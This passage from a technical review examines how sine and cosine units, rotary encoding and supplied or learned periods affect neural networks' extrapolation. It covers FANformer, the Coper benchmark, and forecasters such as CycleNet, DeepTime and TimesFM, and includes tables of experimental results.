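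When periodic units alone replaced the MLP layers, training ended with a loss of 0.693, the same as assigning equal probability to two outcomes. The group takes this as evidence that deep networks need ordinary units. However, SIREN shows that deep stacks of sine layers can train well from suitable starting weights, so the initialisation may have caused the failure.

In image classification, adding FAN raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.63% to 99.67% and lowered it on a coloured version of the digits from 94.52% to 94.23%.

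### FANformer

*FANformer* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved the sines and cosines into the attention part of a language model. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. How well one token's query matches a second token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. FANformer passes each token's vector through a FAN layer before computing these three vectors. The ordinary units in this layer are linear because adding GELU made the results worse.

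In tests on models with between 268 million and 7 billion weights, FANformer needed only 69.2% as many weights as a standard Transformer to reach the same loss. In a separate test with one billion weights, it needed 159.6 billion tokens of text to match a Transformer trained on 200 billion.

The largest training run used one trillion tokens to train a model with 1.1 billion weights. The model averaged 65.6 on eight tests of common sense and basic science. OLMo-1B, the Transformer on which it is based, scored 60.4 after two trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 65.9 after 18 trillion. Dong and colleagues took the other models' scores from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

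In a smaller but better-controlled experiment, six versions with the same number of weights, about a billion each, were trained on roughly 10 billion tokens.

| Change to the Transformer | Training loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.889 | 53.10 |
| Extra linear layer before attention | 2.882 | 53.46 |
| MLP layer before attention | 2.890 | 53.69 |
| FAN layer with GELU before attention | 2.893 | 53.61 |
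| FAN layers in place of the MLP layers | 2.880 | 53.95 |
| FANformer | 2.863 | 55.19 |

The extra linear layer accounts for 0.007 of the 0.026 fall in loss. The sines and cosines account for the other 0.019, since they are the only difference between FANformer and the version with only the extra layer. This does not mean that the model used them to represent periods in the text, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained the mechanism.

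The two trained models were tested on one periodic task, modular addition with $p=113$, with a square block of number pairs left out of the training data. The Transformer's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the middle of the block, while FANformer showed no obvious gap. But FANformer did equally well on the formula $a+2b+3$, which takes no remainder and therefore does not repeat, so its advantage was not specific to periodic tasks.

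### The slope of sine near zero

Jeong and Kim tested sine and cosine separately, mainly on the task of telling a noisy sine wave from pure noise. Each signal had 64 samples, and each wave completed six cycles with a random phase. The network had five convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal, followed by two ordinary layers. The networks in each comparison had the same starting weights and differed only in their activation functions. The ratios in the table give the share of units with each activation.

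| Activations | Passes through the data | Accuracy | Accuracy with ReLU only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sine and cosine, 6:1:1 | 6 | 0.764 | 0.738 |
| ReLU and cosine, 6:2 | 6 | 0.680 | 0.760 |
| ReLU and sine, 6:2 | 6 | 0.809 | 0.734 |
| ReLU and sine, 6:2 | 60 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

Sine units improved performance, while cosine units made it worse. After 60 passes, sine's remaining advantage was not statistically significant, so on this task sine mainly sped up training.

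Jeong and Kim then replaced sine with functions that resemble it near zero but do not repeat. Tanh and a truncated sine did as well as sine. The truncated sine had also matched sine on handwritten digits in 2016. A straight line cut off at −1 and 1 was only slightly slower. The inputs to the activation functions had a standard deviation of about 0.45 in the convolutional layers and 0.85 in the first ordinary layer, so they rarely went beyond the rising part of the sine curve.

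In that range, sine is much steeper than cosine. Their slopes are 1 and 0 at an input of zero, and 0.90 and −0.43 at an input of 0.45. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by these slopes, so a cosine unit learns slowly when its input is near zero, a problem Leerink and colleagues encountered in 1995. A cosine unit also gives the same output for 0.45 and −0.45, so it loses the sign of its input.

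A ReLU unit is "dead" if its input is negative for every training example. Its output and slope are then always zero, so gradient descent no longer changes its weights. In the first ordinary layer, 37% of units were dead in the ReLU network and 17% in the mixture with sine. Replacing a quarter of the ReLU units with sine explains only part of this drop. If none of the sine units were dead, about 22% of the remaining ReLU units were, so the sine units also seem to have reduced the share of ReLU units that were dead.

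The gain in final accuracy was larger on a harder task, identifying 90 people from their heartbeats. A mixture of equal parts ReLU and sine reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for ReLU alone. Batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a standard range, narrowed the gap to 93.2% against 89.7%, but the difference remained significant. Each input was a single heartbeat lasting half a second, so the sine units could not have improved accuracy by learning how the heartbeat repeats.

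### Repetition in time and repetition in a unit's input

Jeong and Kim also argue that a sine unit repeats as its own input increases, whereas the patterns people care about repeat in time or space. The sine units that Lapedes and Farber proposed in 1987 have this limitation. The FAN layers in the forecasting Transformer, which takes past values as input, and in FANformer, which takes representations of words, have it too.

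The argument does not apply when the network's input is time. In FAN's tests on periodic functions, the first layer computes $\sin(\omega x)$ and $\cos(\omega x)$ directly from $x$, so these units repeat along the axis on which the network must extrapolate. Tanh could not replace sine there, because the output of a tanh network approaches a constant far from the data. Jeong and Kim studied classification and did not test extrapolation, so their results cast doubt on the periodic explanation for FAN's gains on reviews, images and forecasts, but not on FAN's ability to extrapolate periodic functions.

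Their account does not fully explain FANformer either, because FANformer's added layer contains no ReLU units that could die. Replacing the layer's sines with tanh or removing its cosines would show whether the same explanation holds for language models, but Dong and colleagues tried neither.

The case against cosine is also weaker than the case against periodicity. In FAN, each cosine is paired with a sine that has the same input, but Jeong and Kim gave every unit its own weights, so their cosines had no such partners. In *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024) tested such pairs in networks that must learn one task after another and that gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Replacing ReLU with sine and cosine pairs in every layer largely prevented this loss on three standard image datasets. Neither sine alone nor Fourier features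 at the input only prevented it.

The explanation of Lewandowski and colleagues also relies on slopes. For an input $z$, the slopes of the pair are $\cos z$ and $-\sin z$, and

$$\cos^2z+\sin^2z=1.$$

At least one of the slopes is therefore always 0.71 or more in size. Where the sine is flat, at the top of its curve, the cosine is at its steepest. Cosine contributes little near zero, but if the weights grow during long training and push the inputs further out, it still passes information where sine cannot. Repetition does play a part, because sine and cosine never flatten out for good as tanh does, but it helps the network to keep learning rather than to recognise periods in the data.

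### What rotary position encoding can carry

Most current language models already use sines and cosines for another purpose, to keep track of word order. Rotary position encoding turns each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. If we treat a pair of coordinates as one complex number, the encoding multiplies the number at position $m$ by $e^{i\theta m}$. Comparing positions $m$ and $n$ then gives

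$$(x_me^{i\theta m})\,\overline{(x_ne^{i\theta n})}=x_m\overline{x_n}\,e^{i\theta(m-n)},$$

where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The result depends on the distance $m-n$ but not on where the two tokens are in the text. A Transformer can therefore learn a rule such as "copy the token six places back" and apply it anywhere.

Liu and colleagues, some of whom also designed FANformer, tested this with repeating strings of digits. The network saw a little over two cycles, such as 9558849558849, and had to continue the string. The training strings had periods of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. With rotary encoding, accuracy stayed high for a period of 7, which was absent from training, but declined for periods of 2, 3, 11 and 12. With the original Transformer's absolute position encoding, accuracy fell sharply even for 7.

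The encoding identifies which earlier token matters, but not how to use it. The Transformer with rotary encoding had low accuracy on every test set when each number had to be double the one a period earlier ($f(t+T)=2f(t)$). It did poorly even on familiar periods, which means it had not learned the task, so the result is weak evidence about generalisation.

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the encoding completes a turn every four positions and the task is to find the remainder when the position is divided by 3. Positions 0 and 1 differ by the same angle as positions 8 and 9, but the first pair has remainders 0 and 1, while the second has 2 and 0. So the difference in angle cannot determine the difference in remainder. This limit applies only to the encoding. A Transformer's other layers can also compute, and small Transformers do learn modular addition. Liu and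 colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out components such as self-attention.

### Combining two periods

Their main test, a dataset called Coper, requires a network to combine two repeating sequences. It adds them digit by digit and keeps only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1, 2, 3 repeated and 1, 2 repeated give

$$2,4,4,3,3,5,$$

after which the result repeats. The combined period is the smallest number that both periods divide, in this case 6.

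The 50,000 training examples used periods from 4 to 14 but left out every pair in which both periods were between 8 and 11. Liu and colleagues measure interpolation with tests on these missing pairs, which they call Hollow. In the Extrapolation tests, at least one period was outside the range from 4 to 14. Some also require longer answers than any in training. Periods of 15 and 16, for example, produce 240 digits, while the longest training sequence has 182.

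The table gives the percentage of correct digits for networks with three and seven layers. Random guessing would score about 10%. Mamba and RWKV are alternatives to the Transformer that work much like recurrent networks.

| Model | Layers | Familiar pairs | Hollow | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 22.6 |
| Transformer | 7 | 99.9 | 57.2 | 32.7 |
| FANformer | 3 | 71.0 | 36.1 | 21.4 |
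| FANformer | 7 | 83.1 | 47.5 | 25.2 |
| Mamba | 3 | 49.4 | 48.4 | 46.7 |
| Mamba | 7 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| RWKV | 3 | 60.5 | 57.9 | 59.5 |
| RWKV | 7 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The Transformer learned the familiar pairs almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. FANformer's sines and cosines did not solve the problem. With three layers it beat the Transformer on Hollow, and with seven it was behind on all three tests. (The paper's headline comparison sets a three-layer Transformer against five-layer versions of the other models, which makes FANformer look better on Hollow than it does at equal depth.)

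RWKV scored highest on both kinds of new pair, and its scores there were close to its score on familiar pairs. Liu and colleagues discount this result because RWKV never fitted the training data well, even after 1,000 passes. It had not learned the full rule, but it had learned enough to predict well over half of the digits correctly, whether or not the periods were familiar.

More layers helped the Transformer on both kinds of new pair, but much more on Hollow than on Extrapolation. Denser data helped only with interpolation. When Liu and colleagues narrowed the range of periods and left out only two pairs, (6, 7) and (7, 7), the three-layer Transformer's score on the missing pairs rose from 29.8% to 56.5%, but its Extrapolation score stayed almost the same, at 22.7%. The Transformer also failed on new pairs when the task was to combine the sequences by circular convolution, a sum of products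 at every shift. It scored 80.6% on familiar pairs, 15.9% on Hollow and 17.8% on Extrapolation.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest language models. Liu and colleagues trained networks of at most seven layers from random weights on this one task, and did not let them write out intermediate steps. Frontier models are far larger, are trained on vast amounts of text and code, and can work through a problem in steps. Performance on Hollow also improved smoothly from three to seven layers, with no sign of a fixed limit.

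Liu and colleagues took the number embeddings from an existing language model, Qwen2.5, and kept them fixed, because trainable embeddings had let networks find shortcuts based on the size of the numbers. This was a further handicap for the networks in Coper, because small Transformers build the circles they use for modular addition in their trainable embeddings. With fixed embeddings, the networks had to build any such circles in later layers.

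### A sine wave written in digits

Liu and colleagues also trained a Transformer and FANformer on $y=\sin x$ between $-3\pi$ and $3\pi$. Both failed to continue the wave outside this range, although the range covers three full periods and FAN had continued periodic functions in the earlier tests.

The difference lies in how the networks received $x$. FAN received it as a single number, while FANformer received it as a string of ten characters, such as +3.1415926, with a separate embedding for each character. No unit in FANformer received the value of $x$, so none could compute $\sin(\omega x)$ directly. The network would first have had to assemble the number correctly from its digits, even for values absent from its training data.

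## Periods in forecasting: supplied, learned or inferred, 2017 to 2026

Forecasting is extrapolation, because the values to predict come later than all the data. Many series that people forecast have seasons, patterns that repeat with the clock or the calendar. Electricity demand, for example, has daily, weekly and yearly seasons. A forecasting model can take the period of a season from its designer, learn it during training, or infer it from the latest values of the series.

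In *Learning Deep Time-index Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2022) divide forecasting models into two types. A time-index model computes each value from its time, and a historical-value model computes it from earlier values. A sine unit at the input repeats in time only in a time-index model, so historical-value models need another way to represent a season.

### Periods supplied by the designer

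Prophet, which Taylor and Letham designed for business forecasts, is a time-index model without a neural network. As Woo and colleagues describe it, Prophet adds up a trend, a periodic part and the effects of holidays:

$$y(t)=g(t)+s(t)+h(t).$$

The periodic part is a short Fourier series for each seasonal cycle, such as a day, a week or a year. The user supplies the periods and the model fits the amplitudes, so each cycle repeats exactly, as it does with harmonic input features.

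Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CycleNet*, supply the period to a historical-value model instead. They store one full cycle as a list of $W$ numbers for each series. For hourly data with a weekly season, $W$ is 168, and one of the numbers belongs to Tuesdays at 9 a.m. The model subtracts the stored cycle $c$ from the recent values, predicts what remains with a small network $F$, and adds the cycle back:

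$$\hat y_{t+h}=c_{(t+h)\bmod W}+F_h(\text{recent values minus their cycle}).$$

The stored numbers start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them together with the weights of $F$, which can be a single linear layer. The designer chooses $W$ from knowledge of the data or from the autocorrelation, which measures how well a series matches a copy of itself shifted in time.

The table shows the mean squared error of the linear version when it predicts the next 96 values from the last 96.

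| Data | Stored cycle | Time covered by 96 values | Error without cycle | Error with cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Week | 4 days | 0.197 | 0.142 |
| Road traffic | Week | 4 days | 0.645 | 0.480 |
| Solar power | Day | 16 hours | 0.286 | 0.208 |
| Electrical transformer, every 15 minutes | Day | 1 day | 0.351 | 0.325 |
| Electrical transformer, hourly | Day | 4 days | 0.384 | 0.377 |

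The stored cycle reduced the error by more than a quarter where the recent values covered less than one period, but by only 2% where they covered four periods. A linear layer given the past four days can copy the daily pattern from its input, but that input doesn't include the same time last week. On electricity, the stored cycle lowered the average error by 21% with four days of past values, and by 6% with two weeks of past values and slightly different preprocessing.

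Giving CycleNet the wrong period did little harm. On the electricity data, cycles of 24, 96 and 144 hours gave errors of 0.195 or 0.196, almost the same as with no cycle. The numbers CycleNet stores for the cycle can stay close to zero when they do not help, and the network still receives the recent values. A wrong period therefore harms it less than it harms a network whose only input is a sine and cosine of that period.

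A cycle that is too long can reduce accuracy even if it is a whole multiple of the true one. On the hourly transformer data, a daily cycle gave an error of 0.377. A weekly cycle gave 0.395, which is worse than using no cycle. Each of the weekly cycle's 168 stored numbers was based on a seventh as many observations as each number in the daily cycle.

The same problem makes yearly cycles difficult. Storing a yearly cycle hour by hour takes 8,760 numbers, and each year of data adds only one observation of each. The electricity record contains 157 weekly cycles but only three yearly ones, about as many as Snake had for its mistaken market forecast. Lin and colleagues estimate that a yearly cycle might need decades of data. A Fourier series needs less data because it assumes a smooth curve. Ten harmonics have only 20 amplitudes, and every observation helps to fit all of them. However, ten harmonics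 cannot reproduce a one-day dip, which is one reason Prophet has a separate holiday term.

CycleNet also assumes that the period never changes. Lin and colleagues give the heartbeat as a counterexample, since its period changes from minute to minute. By default all the series in a dataset share one value of $W$, so datasets that mix periods are a problem too. Outliers distort the stored averages. On road traffic, adding the cycle to iTransformer, a stronger forecaster, lowered the average absolute error by about 2% but raised the squared error by about 5%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to extreme values in the data.

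### Frequencies learned in training

Time2Vec, which Kazemi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Time2Vec*, proposed as a general-purpose input for models that use time, leaves the periods to gradient descent. It turns a time $\tau$ into a list of $k+1$ numbers:

$$\omega_0\tau+\varphi_0,\quad \sin(\omega_1\tau+\varphi_1),\quad\dots,\quad \sin(\omega_k\tau+\varphi_k).$$

The first entry of a Time2Vec vector can follow a trend, and the others can follow seasons. Training adjusts every frequency and phase along with the rest of the model. *Transformer Encoder and Multi-features Time2Vec for Financial Prediction* (2025) uses Time2Vec as an alternative to the Transformer's position encoding that can also capture periodic behaviour.

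The units used to measure time can affect a model's stability. *CORE-BEHRT* (2024), a study of a Transformer for patients' health records, reports that Time2Vec was somewhat unstable until the researchers rescaled time and limited the size of the linear entry. They measured time in hours and multiplied it by $10^{-4}$, which makes a year approximately 1.

This probably helps because the slope of $\sin(\omega\tau+\varphi)$ with respect to $\omega$ is proportional to $\tau$. At $\tau=8{,}760$ hours, changing $\omega$ by 0.001 shifts the wave by more than a full cycle. After the rescaling, the same change shifts it by less than a thousandth of a radian. But in the new units, a yearly wave has an angular frequency of about 7 and a daily wave about 2,600, and gradient descent that starts from small frequencies is unlikely to reach 2,600. The choice of units therefore affects which seasons the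 model can learn, and acts as another bandwidth setting, like $\sigma$ or $\omega_0$.

Aguilar and colleagues compared learned frequencies with the correct one on a task that isolates the period. Each position in a sequence has one of 256 labels, taken from a random list that repeats every $P$ positions. The tokens are random and unrelated to the labels, so the network has to use the position. It trains on four periods and is tested on the next two. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels in the test for $P=128$, averaged over three runs. S4D, like Mamba, is an alternative to the Transformer.

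| Position encoding | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine with period $P$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One learned frequency | 78.2 | 66.3 | 5.5 |
| Four learned frequencies | 32.9 | 66.5 | 33.2 |
| Original Transformer encoding | 99.0 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| None | 99.2 | 99.1 | 59.6 |

With four learned frequencies, these averages seem to combine runs that made no errors with runs that did no better than guessing, which is wrong 99.6% of the time. The spread between runs matches this pattern, with the Transformer apparently succeeding in two of three runs and Mamba in one. All of these runs had zero error over the first four periods, so their performance there did not indicate which ones would fail later.

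In *Neural Functions for Learning Periodic Signal*, Cho, Jo and colleagues (2025) present a network that extracts the periodic pattern from the measurements and uses it to represent the signal. They report better extrapolation on periodic solutions of differential equations and on real-world time series.

### Learning how to continue a series

Woo and colleagues leave the frequencies fixed and train the network to extrapolate. Their model, DeepTime, passes the time through random Fourier features with several values of $\sigma$ and then through an MLP. They cut the training series into many pairs, each with a stretch of past values and the stretch that follows it. For each pair, the model does the following:

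1. It computes the MLP's features $Z$ for the times of the past values $Y$, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the pair.
2. It fits the last layer to the past values by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, which has the exact solution $(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top Y$.
3. It predicts the following stretch with that layer, and gradient descent adjusts the earlier layers to reduce the error of the prediction.

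This method favors features whose fit to the past also predicts later values correctly, whereas ordinary training only favors features that fit the past. Only the last layer changes at forecast time.

On data recorded every 15 minutes from a second electrical transformer, DeepTime predicted the next day with a squared error of 0.166. The same architecture with ordinary training had an error of 3.072, but it does not use the recent values and always gives the same output, so Woo and colleagues concede that the comparison is hardly meaningful. A fairer comparison is with a new network trained from scratch on each stretch of past values, which had an error of 0.251. The sines matter less than the training method. At 336 steps ahead, DeepTime had an error of 0.277, compared with 0.316 without the Fourier features and 0.327 with a SIREN in place of the MLP.

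Adding the date and time of day as inputs made the next-day forecast worse, with an error of 0.226, although it lowered the training error considerably. Woo and colleagues call this memorisation. A full date identifies a particular stretch of the training data, so the network can reproduce what followed it without using the recent values. Calendar information is therefore useful when a model can use it only through a repeating pattern, as in Prophet and CycleNet, but it is risky if it lets the network identify individual days.

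CycleNet, which is given the period, and DeepTime, which learns to extrapolate, were similarly accurate on this transformer's data. Averaged over forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, the error was 0.266 for CycleNet with an MLP and 0.263 for DeepTime. DeepTime could use a much longer stretch of past values, so the comparison slightly favours it.

DeepTime also needs some history at forecast time. Its error for the next day was 0.192 with one day of past values and 0.166 with a week. One day contains only a single cycle, but the trained features already favour continuations that were common in the training data. Refitting the last layer lets the forecast follow gradual changes in the size and timing of a season. Woo and colleagues expect worse results if the past values contain an abrupt change, because the layer then has to fit the old and new behaviour together.

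### Pretrained forecasters and one cycle of a sine wave

TimesFM, which Das and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes learning from other data much further. It is a large network trained in advance on a wide range of time series, and it forecasts a new series from its recent values without changing its weights. TabPFN works similarly on tables, using rows with known answers to predict the answers for new rows.

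Aguilar and colleagues tested both models with sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The two curves stay close even a little beyond the window from $-\pi$ to $\pi$.

| $x$ | $\pi$ | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | $3\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0 | −0.35 | −0.76 | −0.96 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 0.007 | −0.33 | −0.66 | 0.09 | 7.03 | 796 |

Each model received 128 noiseless values of sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and predicted the curve from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. Aguilar and colleagues ran each model with and without $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs. They scored every prediction against both sine and the polynomial. The errors are percentages of the target's average size, so always predicting zero gives an error of 100%.

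| Model | Input | Error if sine is true | Error if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | $x$ | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| MLP | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| TabPFN | $x$ | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | Past values | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | Past values, $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 1.0% | 99.8% |

With the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ as input, TabPFN went from the worst result to the best with no change to its weights. It does not extrapolate beyond the range of its inputs, but with the pair it only has to interpolate. But the pair has a period of exactly $2\pi$, so Aguilar and colleagues had supplied the correct period. The experiment shows that supplying the correct period helps, but it does not test whether a model can find the period itself.

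The last column shows the error when the same assumption is wrong. The polynomial soon reaches the hundreds, so a wave that stays between −1 and 1 is hardly better than predicting zero. Conversely, SINDy, a method that fits polynomials, recovered the polynomial exactly from its values but had an error of more than 9,999% when given values of sine.

Only TimesFM continued the wave reasonably well without being given the period. Its input contained only one cycle, so its tendency to repeat the pattern must have come from earlier training. Aguilar and colleagues confirmed this by giving TimesFM the values of the polynomial. Its forecast was again close to a sine wave, differing from the sine by 9.5% and from the polynomial by 99.8%.

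This preference is sensible for most real series, because seasonal patterns are much more common than ninth-degree polynomials. It allows a pretrained forecaster to work with a shorter history than a model trained from scratch. But users cannot tell from the forecast how much of it comes from their data and how much from pretraining. A forecaster that reads recent values can also adapt to a changed period if those values contain enough of the new pattern. These figures come from the first version of TimesFM and a single smooth wave, so they are weak evidence of how accurate newer forecasters are.

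### Why the training window cannot settle the question

With noiseless data, a careful enough method can tell sine from the polynomial, because the two differ slightly even inside the window. Noise hides the difference, and Aguilar and colleagues calculate by how much. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between two candidate curves in the window. Suppose that someone observes $n$ points with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and has to say which curve produced them. Whatever rule they use, for at least one of the two curves their chance of being right is at most

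$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The proof treats each curve's $n$ values as a point in $n$-dimensional space. The two points are about $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ apart, and noise moves the observed point away from the true one. The best rule is to choose whichever of the two points is nearer to the observed one. This rule fails when the noise along the line between the two points exceeds half the distance, and the formula is the probability that the rule succeeds. Averaging over random positions of the observations can only lower the limit.

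For sine and the polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0016. With 128 observations and noise of 0.01, the limit is 82%. With noise of 0.1, a tenth of the height of the wave, the limit is 54%, little better than chance. Raising it to 95% at that noise level would take about 42,000 observations. The limit applies to every method that uses only data from the window, including cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data as a test. Assuming a smooth curve does not help, because both candidates are smooth.

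Data from just outside the training window do help, because the curves separate there. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues fitted four linear models to 200 samples of sine between $-\pi$ and 0, with noise of 0.01. One model used $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, two used polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and one used only $x$. Cross-validation chose the sine and cosine model in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Testing the models on the next half-cycle, from 0 to $\pi$, gave the right choice every time. The choice was still right in about 99% of trials when the test strip was a fifth as wide as the training window, and in 77 to 90% when it was a twentieth as wide, depending on the number of test points.

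In forecasting, this means training models on all the earlier data and choosing between them by their error on the most recent data. The bound in the proposition does not apply to this experiment because the noise was too low. The window contained enough information to avoid the mistakes that occurred with cross-validation.

### A slightly wrong period

The candidates in that experiment included the correct period. A nearly correct period is harder to detect, as Aguilar and colleagues found when they multiplied the frequency of the input features by a factor $\omega$. The target was a function of two inputs, with period $2\pi$ in each. The training data covered one period of each input, and the test data covered the next. The table gives root-mean-square errors, and always predicting the mean would give an error of 0.369.

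| $\omega$ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.10 | No periodic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the window | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| Error one period later | 0.258 | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.298 | 0.554 |

A 10% error in the supplied frequency has about the same effect on the forecast in either direction, but with a single cycle of training data, only a frequency that is too high raises the training error. The features then repeat before the window ends, as with the 12-hour tide model. If the frequency is too low, the features do not repeat within the window, so the network can fit the data perfectly. The test covered only the next period, and phase drift would make the errors larger in later periods.

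The genetic code uses groups of three DNA letters, so coding regions in every organism have a faint pattern with a period of exactly 3. Aguilar and colleagues trained small Transformers on yeast to recognise coding DNA and tested them on five other organisms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network with standard position encoding scored 0.606 on *E. coli* and 0.445 on the tuberculosis bacterium. A network with features for period 3 scored 0.783 and 0.718. The task was classification rather than forecasting, but the supplied period carried over to real data of a new kind.

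### When the correct period is not enough

Aguilar and colleagues also built a benchmark in which the periods are known, to see what else can go wrong. The target repeats every $2\pi$ in each of its $d$ inputs. Each input therefore corresponds to a position on a circle, and the $d$ inputs together to a point on a torus. The training data cover one period of every input, and the test data lie one period further along in every input. With the sine and cosine of each input as features, the network only has to interpolate.

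With 4,096 training samples, the correct features reduced the error from 0.949 to 0.004 for one input and from 0.289 to 0.028 for eight. The targets combine the average of the $d$ sines, which is easy to learn, with their product, which is hard to learn and shrinks quickly as $d$ grows. For eight inputs, the product contributes only about 0.022 to the target's typical variation, so a network could reach an error of 0.028 without learning the product.

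A second target is the product alone, rescaled to a constant size. The table gives the $R^2$ on the test data, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the mean. The $M^d$ samples correspond to $M$ along each direction.

| Inputs | $M=3$ | $M=4$ | $M=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.78 (81 samples) | 0.66 (256) | 0.99 (625) |
| 6 | −0.79 (729) | 0.70 (4,096) | 0.99 (15,625) |
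| 8 | −0.67 (6,561) | 0.86 (65,536) | Not tested |

Aguilar and colleagues put the threshold at about four samples per direction. By that rule, ten interacting periodic inputs would need about a million samples. The scores inside the window were almost identical, so these were failures of interpolation. The periodic features worked, but the network had too little data to learn the shape of the pattern.

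The amount of data needed depends on how many inputs interact. With four inputs and 256 samples, the $R^2$ was 0.99 or higher when the target combined up to three inputs at a time, and 0.67 when it combined all four. The same network reached 0.99 with 625 samples, so it was large enough to represent the target, although Aguilar and colleagues describe the lower score as a limit on the network's capacity.

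The type of model can limit accuracy, though. The function $\sin x\cos2x$ equals $\frac12(\sin3x-\sin x)$. A linear model given the sines and cosines of $x$ and $2x$ cannot produce $\sin3x$, and its error outside the window was about 82%. An MLP, which can combine the features nonlinearly, had an error of 2.5%. A linear model such as Prophet therefore needs every harmonic of the pattern among its input features.

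Noise also limited accuracy, even with the correct periodic features. The test used four inputs and 4,096 samples of the mixed target, whose standard deviation is 0.246. Noise of 0.1 in the training data raised the error from 0.009 to 0.073. Noise of 0.3 raised it to 0.407, worse than predicting the mean, because the network had fitted the noise. The network without periodic features had a larger error at every noise level, and at 0.3 its error was 0.575, so neither forecast was useful.

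The most surprising failure came when Aguilar and colleagues supplied only some of the periods, giving the network sines and cosines for some of the four inputs and raw values for the rest.

| Inputs with periodic features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error one period later | 0.353 | 0.503 | 0.599 | 0.535 | 0.009 |

Three correct periods out of four gave a worse forecast than none. The target multiplies all four inputs together, so an error in extrapolating along the remaining input affects the whole product. Seasonal patterns can interact in a similar way. If the daily pattern of electricity use differs between summer and winter, a network that receives the time of day as a position on a circle but the time of year as a raw number still has to extrapolate along the time of year.
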